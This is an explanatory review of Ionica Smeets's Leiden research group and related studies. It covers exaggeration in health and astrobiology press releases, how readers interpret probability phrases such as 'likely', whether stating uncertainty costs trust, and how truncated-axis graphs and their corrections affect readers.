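# Ionica Smeets's research on communicating numbers, uncertainty and statistics to the public

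## What has Smeets's group studied, and how does exaggeration reach the news?

Ionica Smeets is a Dutch mathematician and professor of science communication at Leiden University. She earned her doctorate there in 2010 in number theory, the study of whole numbers, with a thesis on continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions). She then worked as a science journalist, wrote popular books and made television programmes, and returned to Leiden as a professor in 2015. She also writes a newspaper column, "Ionica saw a number". In a 2019 Maastricht University interview, *Ionica chose a number (and we made it difficult)*, she said she changed careers partly because, as a journalist, she was annoyed by repeatedly seeing correlations exaggerated into causes and decided to do something about it herself.

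Numbers are one strand of a wider programme. The publications on her staff page, Leiden University's *Ionica Smeets*, also cover animals in children's picture books, hydrologists' jargon, pandemic videos and quantum physics in newspapers. Her regular co-authors on numbers and news are Sanne Willems, from psychology at Leiden, the statistician Casper Albers, the postdoctoral researcher Winnifred Wijnker, and Peter Burger, a journalism scholar at the Leiden fact-checking project News Checkers. In varying combinations they have surveyed what people understand by words such as "likely", tested misleading graphs on readers, and counted exaggerations in the news. A few terms recur across this work:

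- A *probability phrase* is a word or expression that states a probability or frequency without a number, such as "likely" or "almost never".
- The *90% range* is the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which holds the middle 90% of respondents' answers. With 1,000 answers, it leaves out the 50 lowest and the 50 highest.
- A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages: from 20% to 30% is ten percentage points.
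- A *truncated axis* is a vertical axis that does not start at zero, so that differences look larger than they are. Smeets (2023), in *Why we aren’t always convinced by facts*, gives the example of a chart of body height that starts at 1.50 metres and makes a Dutch person look three times as tall as an Indonesian.
- *Graph literacy* is the ability to read values from a graph, compare them and draw conclusions from them, for instance to see how far one bar exceeds another. The group measures it with a four-question test.
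- A *correction* is an accurate redrawing, visual cue or written warning for readers of a misleading graph, such as the same bars drawn from zero.
- The *rating scale of 0 to 100* is a slider from "very small" to "very big" on which participants judge a difference in a graph. Someone who finds the difference middling stops near 50.
- A *content analysis* is a study that codes texts or images by fixed rules and counts what they contain, such as the number of headlines that claim a cause. It does not measure what readers understand.
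- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes: it rains on about 70% of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

### Exaggeration in health news

A university that wants coverage for a new study usually sends journalists a press release, which its press officers write together with the researchers. In *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), including Smeets and Burger, examined whether exaggeration in Dutch health news arises in the newsroom or earlier. They collected 129 press releases from 2015 and the 185 news articles that followed. Each release came from a Dutch university or university medical centre and covered one peer-reviewed health study.

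Two coders graded the strongest claim in each text on a six-step scale. The two lowest steps are no mention of a relation and an explicit denial ("wine does not cause cancer"). Above them are a correlation ("wine linked to cancer"), two degrees of possible cause, and a definite cause ("wine causes cancer"). A press release or news article counted as exaggerated if its strongest claim ranked higher than the paper's. In one case, the researchers had reported that people in creative professions had Parkinson's disease less often, but both the press release and the news stories claimed that creative work protects against it.

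Among texts that made a causal statement, 20% of the releases and 28% of the articles went beyond the paper. Exaggeration appeared in 34 of the 37 articles that followed an exaggerated release (92%), compared with 6 of the 105 that followed an accurate one (6%). Articles were therefore about 16 times as likely to contain exaggeration when the release did, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 7 to 35. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats every article as independent, although the 37 articles came from only 15 releases.

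The link between exaggeration in press releases and in the news is still solid. Schat and colleagues had borrowed their design from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), who compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with 668 news stories in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. A later British team, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), adjusted for the clustering in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They found exaggerated causal claims in 82% of articles that followed an exaggerated release and in 16% of those that followed an accurate one. They found no such link for exaggerated health advice, perhaps because their rules also counted sensible warnings added by journalists, such as advice not to eat too much chocolate.

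A second Dutch finding is much shakier. Of the 21 exaggerated releases 15 made the news (71%), against 42 of the 85 accurate ones (49%). Schat and colleagues write in their conclusion that exaggerated releases "result in" more news articles, though they had warned shortly before that their results were only correlational. The difference is also barely significant: had one of those 15 releases gone unreported, the confidence interval would have included no difference at all. Bratton and colleagues found practically identical coverage for causal claims, 57% against 56%. (Smeets writes a column for one of the newspapers in the Dutch sample. She declared this, and took no part in collecting, coding or analysing the data.)

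Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, pooled the Dutch data with the British data from 2011 to test whether readers could use a quote from someone outside the study as a quick sign that an article is trustworthy. They shortened the scale to five steps because readers see little difference between "linked to" and "might cause". Of the 46 articles that quoted an outside expert, 6 contained exaggeration (13%), compared with 172 of the 612 that did not (28%). At the higher rate, about 13 of the 46 would have contained exaggeration, so the result depends on about seven articles. Most fresh quotes came from the study's own authors, and articles with any fresh quote contained exaggeration about as often (28%) as those without (26%).

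The coders recorded who was quoted but not what they said. An expert's doubts may have tempered a story, or journalists who have time to call an outside expert may write more carefully. Bossema and colleagues conclude that articles with an outside expert contain less exaggeration, but also write that their sample cannot show a direct relation. The second statement is safer. Such quotes are also of little use to readers as a check for exaggeration, because only about 7% of articles had one.

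### Does the press release cause the exaggeration?

Exaggerated press releases and exaggerated articles will occur together if journalists copy press officers' mistakes. They would also occur together if a researcher oversold the finding to both the press officer and a reporter, or if writers tend to exaggerate certain subjects. Journalists may also take a claim from the paper itself or from another news site. Schat and colleagues could not rule this out, although their coders often found passages that journalists had copied word for word from the release.

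Separating these explanations requires a trial that changes press releases at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran one in Britain, without Smeets, and reported it in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine press offices sent in drafts, 312 of which entered the analysis, and the researchers randomly chose which changes to suggest for each. One suggestion was to match the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for correlations and plain causal language for experiments. Another was to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some drafts got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press officers were free to refuse the changes. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each belonged to.

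| Share of news items with... | Suggestion made vs not made (randomised) | Final release worded this way vs not (correlational) |
|---|---|---|
| a headline that fits the evidence | 56% vs 52% | 60% vs 32% |
| a main claim that fits the evidence | 62% vs 60% | 67% vs 39% |
| a statement on cause and effect | 15% vs 10% | 20% vs under 1% |

Only the middle column preserves the benefit of random assignment, and in that column only the headline difference is statistically significant. That difference came entirely from the drafts with both suggestions (62%). Drafts with only the claim-matching suggestion had a rate of 49%, slightly below the control group's 52%.

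The trial couldn't settle whether press releases drive the news, although its result seems to count against the idea. Many press officers were already writing carefully, so the main claim fitted the evidence in 82% of the releases without a suggestion and in 91% of those with one. If the 28-point gap for main claims in the right-hand column were entirely causal, this nine-point improvement would raise accuracy in the news by about two and a half points. The trial found a rise of two points, but it could not reliably distinguish an effect that small from no effect.

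The bottom row shows that reporters almost never explained on their own that a study could not show cause and effect. When the release included such a sentence, a fifth of the news items did too, presumably because reporters took it from the release. Caution also did not detectably reduce coverage, as 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence.

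### From "most likely" to "very likely"

Health exaggeration is fairly easy to define, since a correlation is not a cause. In the search for life beyond Earth nobody knows the answer yet, and some speculation belongs to the work. Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere*, with Smeets as a co-author, therefore counted speculations and promises without judging whether each was justified. They gathered 188 papers, 170 press releases and 272 articles from six newspapers in five countries, published between 1996 and 2024, and coded five kinds of speculation and three kinds of promise. Agreement between coders averaged about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The most common kinds were these:

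| Speculation or promise | Papers | Press releases | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for life may exist elsewhere | 22.8% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| Life may exist elsewhere | 14.3% | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| The result matters for the search for life | 5.3% | 28.2% | 23.9% |
| New technology will bring answers | 11.7% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| The search is making progress | 5.8% | 22.9% | 20.5% |

Most of the promotion of a result's importance came from press officers, while speculation about extraterrestrial life increased again in newspapers. When a news article speculated that life exists elsewhere, the speculation came from a study author in 45% of cases and appeared unattributed in the journalist's own text in 48%, with some overlap.

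In one example, researchers compared the planets around the star TRAPPIST-1 and concluded that two of them were the most likely to be habitable. This was a ranking, so even those two could be unlikely to be habitable. The press release opened with two planets "most likely to be habitable" but left out the comparison. The headline in *The Guardian* then called them "very likely habitable", a claim of high probability that the researchers had never made.

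Press releases can also be more restrained than the paper, as they were for a 2023 paper on the planet K2-18b, in which the researchers wrote of "possible evidence of life" based on a very weak signal. Albergaria and colleagues selected only stories that touched on life beyond Earth and had both a paper and a press release, so their percentages do not show how common speculation is in astronomy news as a whole.

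Smeets and Wijnker, with Kirsten, Joubert and colleagues, analysed 136 data visualisations from science stories published in October 2022 (*Off the charts*, 2025). Of these, 55 came from two South African news sites and 81 from CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers coded type of graph, titles and sources, colour, text, extra visual elements, emphasis and purpose. Bar charts and line graphs made up almost half the sample. The American graphics named their data source more often (77 of 81, against 38 of 55 South African ones). Only 12 of the 136 explained in words how their parts related to each other.

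Kirsten and colleagues advise journalists to label parts of a graph, use a few colours and be willing to use simple charts. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one coder's judgement. That coder went through the final set alone and recoded a tenth of it three weeks later as a check. No readers took part, so the study could not measure whether the labels helped anyone.

### Universities first

Smeets concludes from the work on press releases that improvement should start with the universities. In an interview for Scientific American's *Statistics Are Being Abused, but Mathematicians Are Fighting Back*, she said that universities blame the media and the schools, while journalists blame the universities. She added that most media will get a finding right if the university does. In the Dutch sample, 34 of the 40 exaggerated articles followed an exaggerated press release, but the trial does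 not support a causal claim as strong as hers. Her argument that universities are responsible hardly depends on that claim, because a university answers for what it publishes whether or not a journalist copies it.

Smeets also considers the public's role. A lawyer once told her that he had won a case thanks to one of her lectures. He had used it to make a misleading chart, and his opponent didn't notice that it was misleading. Smeets considered giving up such lectures, then decided that more people needed to hear them.

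In February 2023, Smeets gave a lecture for Leiden University's 448th anniversary on how accurate information may still fail to persuade. Scientists often assume that the public lacks knowledge, interest or trust, and that good explanation will fill the gap, a view researchers call the deficit model. Smeets objected that the gap is often imaginary, citing a Dutch poll in which science scored 7.4 for trust, the highest of all institutions. She also pointed to a body of research in which explanation alone did little for the relationship between science and society.

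Her other argument was about values. A researcher can look for biological ways to control crop pests or for less harmful pesticides. Either project can yield objective knowledge, but choosing between them involves values, and citizens will interpret the results according to what they think the problem is. She therefore prefers public engagement, in which researchers involve people and listen to them, to one-way explanation. The group's studies of numbers do not test this argument, because they examine what people understand rather than what convinces them.

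Smeets was also surprised that colleagues who demand evidence in their research rely on intuition when they communicate it. She advised them to talk now and then to the people they address and find out how those people interpret the information.

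## What probability do people hear in a word such as "likely"?

When *The Guardian* called two planets "very likely habitable", readers had to judge for themselves how probable that was. Doctors, weather forecasters and, lately, language models also use such phrases, and people may take them to mean a very different probability from the one intended. Health guidelines, for instance, use "common" only for side effects that 1–10% of patients get. But when Knapp, Raynor and Berry told patients in a 2004 study that constipation was a common side effect, the patients estimated on average that 34% of people would get it.

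In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) measured how much people differ in the probability they hear in such phrases. The 2020 journal version added the 90% ranges.

### 29 phrases, 881 readers

The team began with 131 Dutch phrases, some from earlier Dutch studies and some translated from English. They cut the list to 29 by keeping only phrases that appeared at least 100 times on the news site nu.nl, limiting frequency words such as "often" to the ten most common, and dropping some near-duplicates.

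Each phrase appeared in an everyday sentence, such as "It is likely that this plan succeeds" or "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked". The twelve sentences were deliberately unspecific, because nobody has strong expectations about an unnamed plan or hotel. Respondents moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how probable they thought the event was. They saw the phrases one at a time, in random order, and couldn't go back, because some people in a pilot had based their answers on earlier ones. The survey had twelve versions, each pairing the phrases with different sentences, so each respondent saw each phrase in only one sentence.

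Between July and November 2018, 881 native speakers of Dutch completed the survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 11% to 55% for "sometimes", from 41% to 86% for "probable", and from 70% to 96% for "almost always". One reader may therefore take "probable" to mean slightly less likely than not, while another takes it to mean very likely. The Dutch word for "probable" was *vermoedelijk*, which could also be translated as "presumably". No phrase reliably meant 50%. That was the most common answer for "maybe", "possible" and "chance", but many people answered well below it.

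Respondents agreed more about extreme words. The 90% ranges of "always", "certain" and "impossible" were about 20 percentage points wide. "Never" was an exception, with a 95th percentile of 32%, which means about 44 people gave it a chance of roughly one in three or more. In Leiden University's *Probability words* (2021), Willems suggested that people who gave such words a 10% chance may have been thinking "never say never". That explanation is reasonable for 10% but less so for 32%, and some of these respondents may have misread the sentence or slipped with the slider. In *CAPphrase* (2026), which drew on a larger English-language quiz, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski removed answers very far from a phrase's average in case someone had made a similar mistake, such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

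The average probabilities for opposite words did not always add up to 100%. "Likely" averaged 75% and "unlikely" 16%, for a total of 91%. Seemingly equivalent sentences can therefore suggest different probabilities. If a doctor says a treatment "is likely to work", that suggests a 75% chance of success to the average respondent. If the doctor says it "is unlikely to fail", that suggests a 16% chance of failure, and so an 84% chance of success. Willems and colleagues point out that a 1967 study of the English words found nearly the same averages, 72% and 18%.

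Other pairs, such as "almost always" and "almost never", came closer to 100%. "Certain" and "uncertain" added up to far more, often about 150%, because people use "uncertain" to mean something like "maybe", rather than the opposite of "certain".

### Statisticians disagree too

Of the 881 respondents, 226 called themselves statisticians, a label that the survey also offered to anyone who ran statistical analyses at least monthly. For each of the 29 probability phrases, their average was within four points of everyone else's, and they disagreed among themselves about as much as other respondents did. On extreme phrases, they may have agreed with one another slightly more than the others did.

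The researchers did not test the differences between the groups statistically, because the answers were distributed so irregularly. That is not a very good reason, since a permutation test (which reshuffles people between the groups at random to see how large a difference chance produces) works with any distribution. With this many respondents, a four-point difference would probably be statistically significant. Even so, it is tiny compared with the 45-point range for "probable", so statisticians who write "probable" to each other run much the same risk of misunderstanding as when they write it to the public.

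Smeets and Albers had found a different pattern in an earlier survey of technical vocabulary, *Flooded by jargon* (Venhuizen, Hut and colleagues, 2019). The survey compared 34 hydrologists with 119 people approached on the streets of Manchester. Participants chose one of four definitions for each of twelve water-related terms, and one of four photographs for each of ten.

| Term | Definition that most hydrologists chose | Hydrologists | Laypeople |
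|---|---|---|---|
| River basin | Area whose surface runoff has a common outlet | 94% | 13% |
| River | Large stream that naturally drains a basin | 88% | 15% |
| Discharge | Volume of water passing a cross-section of a river per unit of time | 100% | 45% |
| Groundwater | Water below the surface in the saturated zone | 79% | 36% |
| Flood | Overflow onto land that water does not normally cover | 76% | 88% |

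Most laypeople (71%) defined a river as a path of fresh water flowing into the ocean. When they had to pick a photograph of a river, their choices hardly differed from the hydrologists', so the two groups differ over the technical definition rather than over what a river is. Venhuizen and colleagues conclude that pictures may be clearer than words, but only "river" and "flood" were tested in both forms. Other words, such as "aquifer", were compared with photographs of different things, such as geysers, which are easier to recognise.

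Unlike hydrologists, who share a definition of "river basin", statisticians have no shared definition of "likely", so they can't resolve differences in how experts and the public understand the word by teaching the public what experts mean.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

The 90% ranges probably overstate how much people differ when they read a phrase in the same sentence. They pool the answers to all twelve sentences, and the average for a single phrase differed by up to 20 points between sentences. About 73 people answered each combination of phrase and sentence, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the width of the ranges therefore comes from differences between the sentences, which were about things such as a football match or a suitcase. Willems and colleagues considered their sentences neutral because none consistently raised or lowered answers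 across the phrases, but a sentence could still raise the estimate for one phrase and lower it for another.

The neutral sentences also remove the effect of readers' expectations. People hear a higher probability in "it is likely to rain in Manchester next June" than in the same sentence about Barcelona, because they already expect more rain in Manchester. Most real messages are about things readers have expectations about, such as an election or their own illness. The survey cannot show whether people would disagree more or less in those cases.

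One answer per phrase also cannot show how vague the phrase is to a single person. Someone who puts "possible" at 50% may mean about half, or may think the word covers everything from 1% to 99% and have left the slider in the middle. The 2019 version of the paper acknowledged this and suggested that later studies ask for a lower and an upper bound. In Kucharski's quiz, more than 5,000 participants instead chose which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. They saw one pair again at the end, to test whether their answers were consistent.

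The sample was also unusual. The researchers invited people through their Twitter accounts and the mailing lists of statistical societies, and 58% of the non-statisticians had an academic education. Willems and colleagues argue that a more varied group might have disagreed even more, which is plausible, though they cannot confirm it with their data. The averages do seem fairly stable. A Dutch study from 1992 covered ten of the same frequency words, and for nine of them the averages in the two studies differed by no more than three points.

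### Putting a number beside the word

Many organisations try to solve the problem with a table that defines each phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested whether the public reads the phrases that way. They collected almost 11,000 responses to eight sentences from IPCC reports, in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

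One group of participants read the sentences with the IPCC's table available. The other group read sentences that included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Including the range raised the share of estimates that fell within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". The share rose by ten percentage points for "likely" and by six or seven for "unlikely". Most people still gave an estimate outside the range. This may be partly because the IPCC's categories overlap, so anything above 90% is both "likely" and "very likely".

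Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, proposed changing the definitions as well. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from what American participants meant by the phrases in daily life, then tested them on answers from British and Australian participants. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. That is roughly as much as the numbers in brackets achieved. However, people tend to interpret extreme phrases as less extreme, so a scale based on ordinary usage has few words for a probability of 97%.

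The best evidence for brackets comes from *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), an Australian-led study. Its 924 participants read statements from American intelligence reports, which use probability phrases with official ranges that do not overlap. Some saw only the phrase. Others could also find its range by clicking on a table, hovering over the phrase or reading it in brackets. Everyone gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of the probability the report writers meant.

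| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Overlap here is the length that two ranges share divided by the total length they cover. If a participant reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, they share 10 of 19 percentage points, or 53%. This measure is harsh because even a narrow range well inside the official one gets a reduced score. The best estimates are less discouraging.

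The table and the hover function did little because people rarely used them. Fewer than half of the participants ever clicked on the table, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. With brackets, the answer to the researchers' question was printed in the sentence itself. The experiment shows that people notice a range and mostly accept it as the intended meaning, but not that they make better decisions as a result.

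Willems and colleagues cite both studies in the 2020 version and advise communicators to always put numbers beside probability phrases. Later evidence casts doubt on whether the phrase is needed. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It described a probability as "likely", "60%–90%", or both. The combination worked better than the word alone but no better than the number alone on all three measures of agreement.

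Adding a word to a number can even make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk of a side effect when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" was added. In another kind of experiment, people see a chart of how far lava flowed in past eruptions and name a distance that is "unlikely" next time. Many choose a value beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, found that people did this both with the word alone and with "unlikely (20% likelihood)". They therefore tested the reverse order too, and Willems and colleagues conclude from their results that the order may influence what people understand. If so, it would be better to put the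 number before the word than in brackets after it, as is usually done.

An earlier conference paper, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, found the same preference for extreme values, but estimates were more accurate with word and number together than with the number alone. All these studies support giving the number. It is much less clear whether to add a word, and someone who wants one would do better to put it after the number, as in "a 20% chance, so unlikely". Willems said in 2021 that the literature was not entirely clear about the best format.

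### What words do that numbers don't

Teigen (2025), a psychologist who has studied probability phrases since the 1980s, points out that they convey a direction as well as a probability. "There is a chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is uncertain" to its not happening, even when both stand for the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

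Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, add that probability words can save face and subtly influence what the receiver does. This is useful in conversation, but it is a good reason for doctors and intelligence analysts to be wary of such words. A patient, for example, can receive a recommendation that nobody has openly made. A doctor who thinks a 30% chance is worth taking can give the number and then say that the chance is worth taking.

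People also choose words because a number can seem more precise than their knowledge. In the experiments of *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, the preference for words depended on the kind of uncertainty, but this pattern became much weaker when the researchers held precision constant. People therefore seem to prefer words largely because they are vague. Numbers can be vague too, and the 2019 version of the Dutch paper suggests wordings such as "at least 80% chance of rain" or "roughly one third of the voters". Wintle and colleagues report that when a Canadian intelligence unit tried numerical probabilities from 2004 to 2011, analysts resisted at first but later got used to them.

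### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators may still worry that people will trust a number less if they are told it is uncertain. Smeets's group has not tested this in its work on probability phrases. A University of Cambridge team, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), ran the main experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, and reported them in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

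In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range (not a statistically significant drop) and 3.51 with the verbal statement of uncertainty. Trust in the writers of the report fell only with the verbal statement, from 4.55 to 4.19.

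Three further online experiments varied the wording, the size of the uncertainty and the subject. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and left trust in the source almost unchanged. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. One experiment used figures on migration, a contentious subject in Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty.

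Readers could see from the range how far off the estimate might be, whereas those given the sentence had to guess. They judged the number much more uncertain as a result, so it was sensible for them to trust it less. The finding therefore does not simply show that numbers preserve trust and words destroy it. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly argue that people who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain can reasonably trust it less when they learn that it is. Readers paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. Doubling or halving the range did not significantly change how uncertain they thought the number was, presumably because they did not know what range was normal for unemployment.

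The team also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Neither "an estimated 3.9%" nor "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" significantly lowered trust in the figure or in the statisticians behind it. This is encouraging for ranges, although the readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians. The test is weak evidence about words, because the article did not include the kind of sentence that had reduced trust in the other experiments, and adding only "estimated" had not even made people see the number as uncertain.

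A later experiment on Covid statistics, with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, found the same pattern. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that giving a range made people trust the number slightly less but did not affect their trust in the source, while a vague statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

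All of these experiments concern figures about the past or present, such as how many people are unemployed. "Likely" usually describes something that has not happened yet, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. When a forecaster says "70%", the event will fail to happen three times in ten, and the public may then decide that the forecast was wrong. A statistician who gives a range does not face this risk.

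## Do misleading graphs mislead readers, and do corrections help?

A number is less open to interpretation than a word such as "likely", but a graph can still make it look large or small. In three of its experiments, the group asked people to judge graphs with truncated axes. Its content analysis of science graphics did not involve readers.

Smeets and Albers ran the first of these with Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*. The team invented a bird, the Bluebeak, so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. Some American adults read that the bird was endangered in Denmark, and others read that it was an invader damaging the country's ecosystem. All of them saw a line graph of its rising numbers. The vertical axis started at zero for some participants. For the others, it started two standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the average, so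 the same rise looked steeper.

Participants then judged the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), estimated by what percentage the population had grown, and took the four-question graph literacy test. These are the averages for the 247 people in the analysis:

| | Axis from zero | Truncated axis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated increase, invasive bird | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Estimated increase, endangered bird | 17.3% | 28.4% |
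| Opinion, invasive bird | 2.21 | 2.43 |
| Opinion, endangered bird | 4.07 | 4.28 |

The story moved opinions by 1.86 points, and Driessen and colleagues conclude that context has more impact than a misleading axis. The comparison is not quite fair, because the story determines whether more Bluebeaks are good or bad news, while the axis can only change how many more there seem to be. A steeper line should also have raised opinions among people who read that the bird was endangered and lowered them among people who read that it was invasive, but opinions rose by about 0.2 in both groups. Exaggeration cannot explain why people who had read about a harmful invader were slightly happier when its numbers seemed to rise faster. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether truncated axes sway opinions.

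The estimates are more informative because they have a right answer, although the paper gives it as about 16% in one place and 19.4% in another. The average estimate was 19.3% with the normal graph and 28.8% with the truncated one. People who saw the truncated graph overestimated the increase by an average of roughly 9 or 13 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct, but the difference between the two groups is 9.5 points either way.

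### Did graph literacy make the effect vanish?

Driessen and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the axis had no significant impact on the estimates. In their first statistical model, truncating the axis raised estimates by 9.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.86 to 12.39). They then added graph literacy and an interaction term, which lets the effect of the axis vary with graph literacy. The coefficient for the type of graph fell to 5.68 and was no longer significant, so they concluded that the effect "vanishes".

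It doesn't, because the coefficient no longer means the same thing. In a model with this interaction, it is the effect of truncation on someone with a literacy score of zero. For everyone else, the effect also depends on the interaction coefficient, 1.96:

effect of truncation = 5.68 + 1.96 × literacy score

The average score was about 1.74, so recalculating from the published coefficients gives an effect of 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74, or about 9.1 percentage points, for the average participant. This is nearly the same as in the model without literacy.

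The effect lost significance for a similar reason. Nearly all scores lay close to the average, so the estimate at zero is an extrapolation, with a confidence interval from –7 to 18. If the researchers had subtracted the average from everyone's score before fitting the model, as is common practice, the coefficient would have been about 9.1 and almost certainly significant. The same recalculation for opinions gives an effect of 0.38 – 0.07 × 1.74, or about 0.26, with literacy in the model, close to the 0.25 without it.

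Driessen and colleagues also conclude that truncation mainly affects the estimates of people with low graph literacy. Yet their coefficients give a larger effect for people with two correct answers (9.6 percentage points) than for people with one (7.6). This difference is far from significant, and the literacy test hardly distinguished between participants. The researchers write that a quarter of them showed decent graph literacy, while the rest answered only one or two questions correctly. That many high scores are impossible given the averages and standard deviations in the paper's table.

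According to the discussion section, outliers also stayed in the data, but the researchers had excluded 41 people for extreme estimates. One participant had answered 3,000%, perhaps because the axis ended at 3,000 and they thought the question was about the final number of birds. If the truncated graph prompted more of these answers, excluding them will have made its effect look smaller.

Driessen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from earlier findings because they used line graphs rather than bar charts. But Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020) compared the two in *Truncating the Y-Axis* and found that truncation had about the same effect on both. They asked 40 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how large or fast the changes in 48 charts seemed. Ratings were 0.36 points higher when the axis started at 25% than when it started at zero. This result and the nine-point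 effect on estimates make it hard to argue that truncated line graphs are harmless.

### Four ways to correct a bar chart

Later in 2022, the group published *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on correcting the false impressions such charts give. They showed 441 Americans charts based on World Health Organization data, each with two bars that differed by 10–20%. Half of the participants saw a chart with a truncated axis, and the other half saw the same chart with an axis starting at zero. One truncated chart compared malaria treatments in Nigeria and Uganda on an axis from 3 to 4 million. Participants rated each difference from 0 to 100.

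Each participant first rated four misleading and four accurate charts. They then saw the four misleading ones again with one of these corrections, chosen at random:

- an accurate redrawing, with the bars starting at zero
- an arrow pointing to the truncated axis
- a written note that the axis was truncated
- a general written warning that the chart might distort the data

Participants then rated eight new charts without corrections. A week later, 400 of them returned to rate the original eight charts and eight more new ones.

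Ratings of the misleading charts fell by 12 points on average when people saw the correction. When they saw the same misleading charts a week later, their ratings were still 6 points lower than at the start. The researchers define the misled score as a person's rating of a misleading chart minus the median rating that other people gave the accurate version. This score averaged 32 points before the corrections, so the corrections removed a little over a third of the exaggeration at first and about a fifth after a week. For new misleading charts, the score was 28 both immediately and a week later, so most of the misleading effect remained.

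The accurate redrawing lowered ratings significantly more than the other three corrections. This is not very surprising, because people who got it could see an accurate chart when they answered. According to Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts*, the redrawing appeared alongside the misleading version, while the other groups saw only the misleading bars with a cue or text. A week later, when everyone saw the misleading charts again without corrections, none of the four methods had a detectable advantage.

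Fact-checkers still have good reason to redraw a misleading graph, since their readers can see both versions together, but there is no evidence that the effect lasts longer than that of a warning. For new charts shown straight after the corrections, the written note about the axis worked best, probably because it points to something people can check in any bar chart. This advantage too was gone after a week.

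### What would have happened without a correction?

The experiment had no untreated group, which Wijnker and colleagues considered unnecessary because they had measured everyone's ratings before the corrections. Comparing ratings from before and after shows that they fell, but not whether the corrections caused the fall. Participants rated 20 charts in the first survey and 16 in the second, and someone who has already seen a dozen differences of 10–20% may find the next one less impressive.

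Readers also rated accurate charts lower after the corrections. Wijnker and colleagues interpret this as caution, since earlier research found that warnings about deceit make people more reserved about information in general. If they are right, a drawback of corrections is that readers also start to discount accurate graphs. But ratings could also have fallen because people got used to the charts. Including a group that rated the same charts twice without any correction could have distinguished these explanations.

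This problem affects some results more than others. Each participant saw a randomly chosen correction, so the comparison between the four methods is sound. A general decline should also have little effect on the misled score, because the score compares misleading and accurate charts from the same stage of the survey. However, the new charts were about different subjects from the first ones, and they may have exaggerated slightly less to begin with. That alone could account for a drop from 32 to 28.

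### Young adults in vocational education

The American participants were better educated than average, so for the follow-up, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (2026), Wijnker, Burger and colleagues turned to young people in Dutch vocational education, whom researchers rarely study. The team first visited six school classes, but many students clicked through the questionnaire without much attention, and the researchers set those answers aside. They based the study on interviews with ten students and a new online survey, which 130 of 206 recruits completed.

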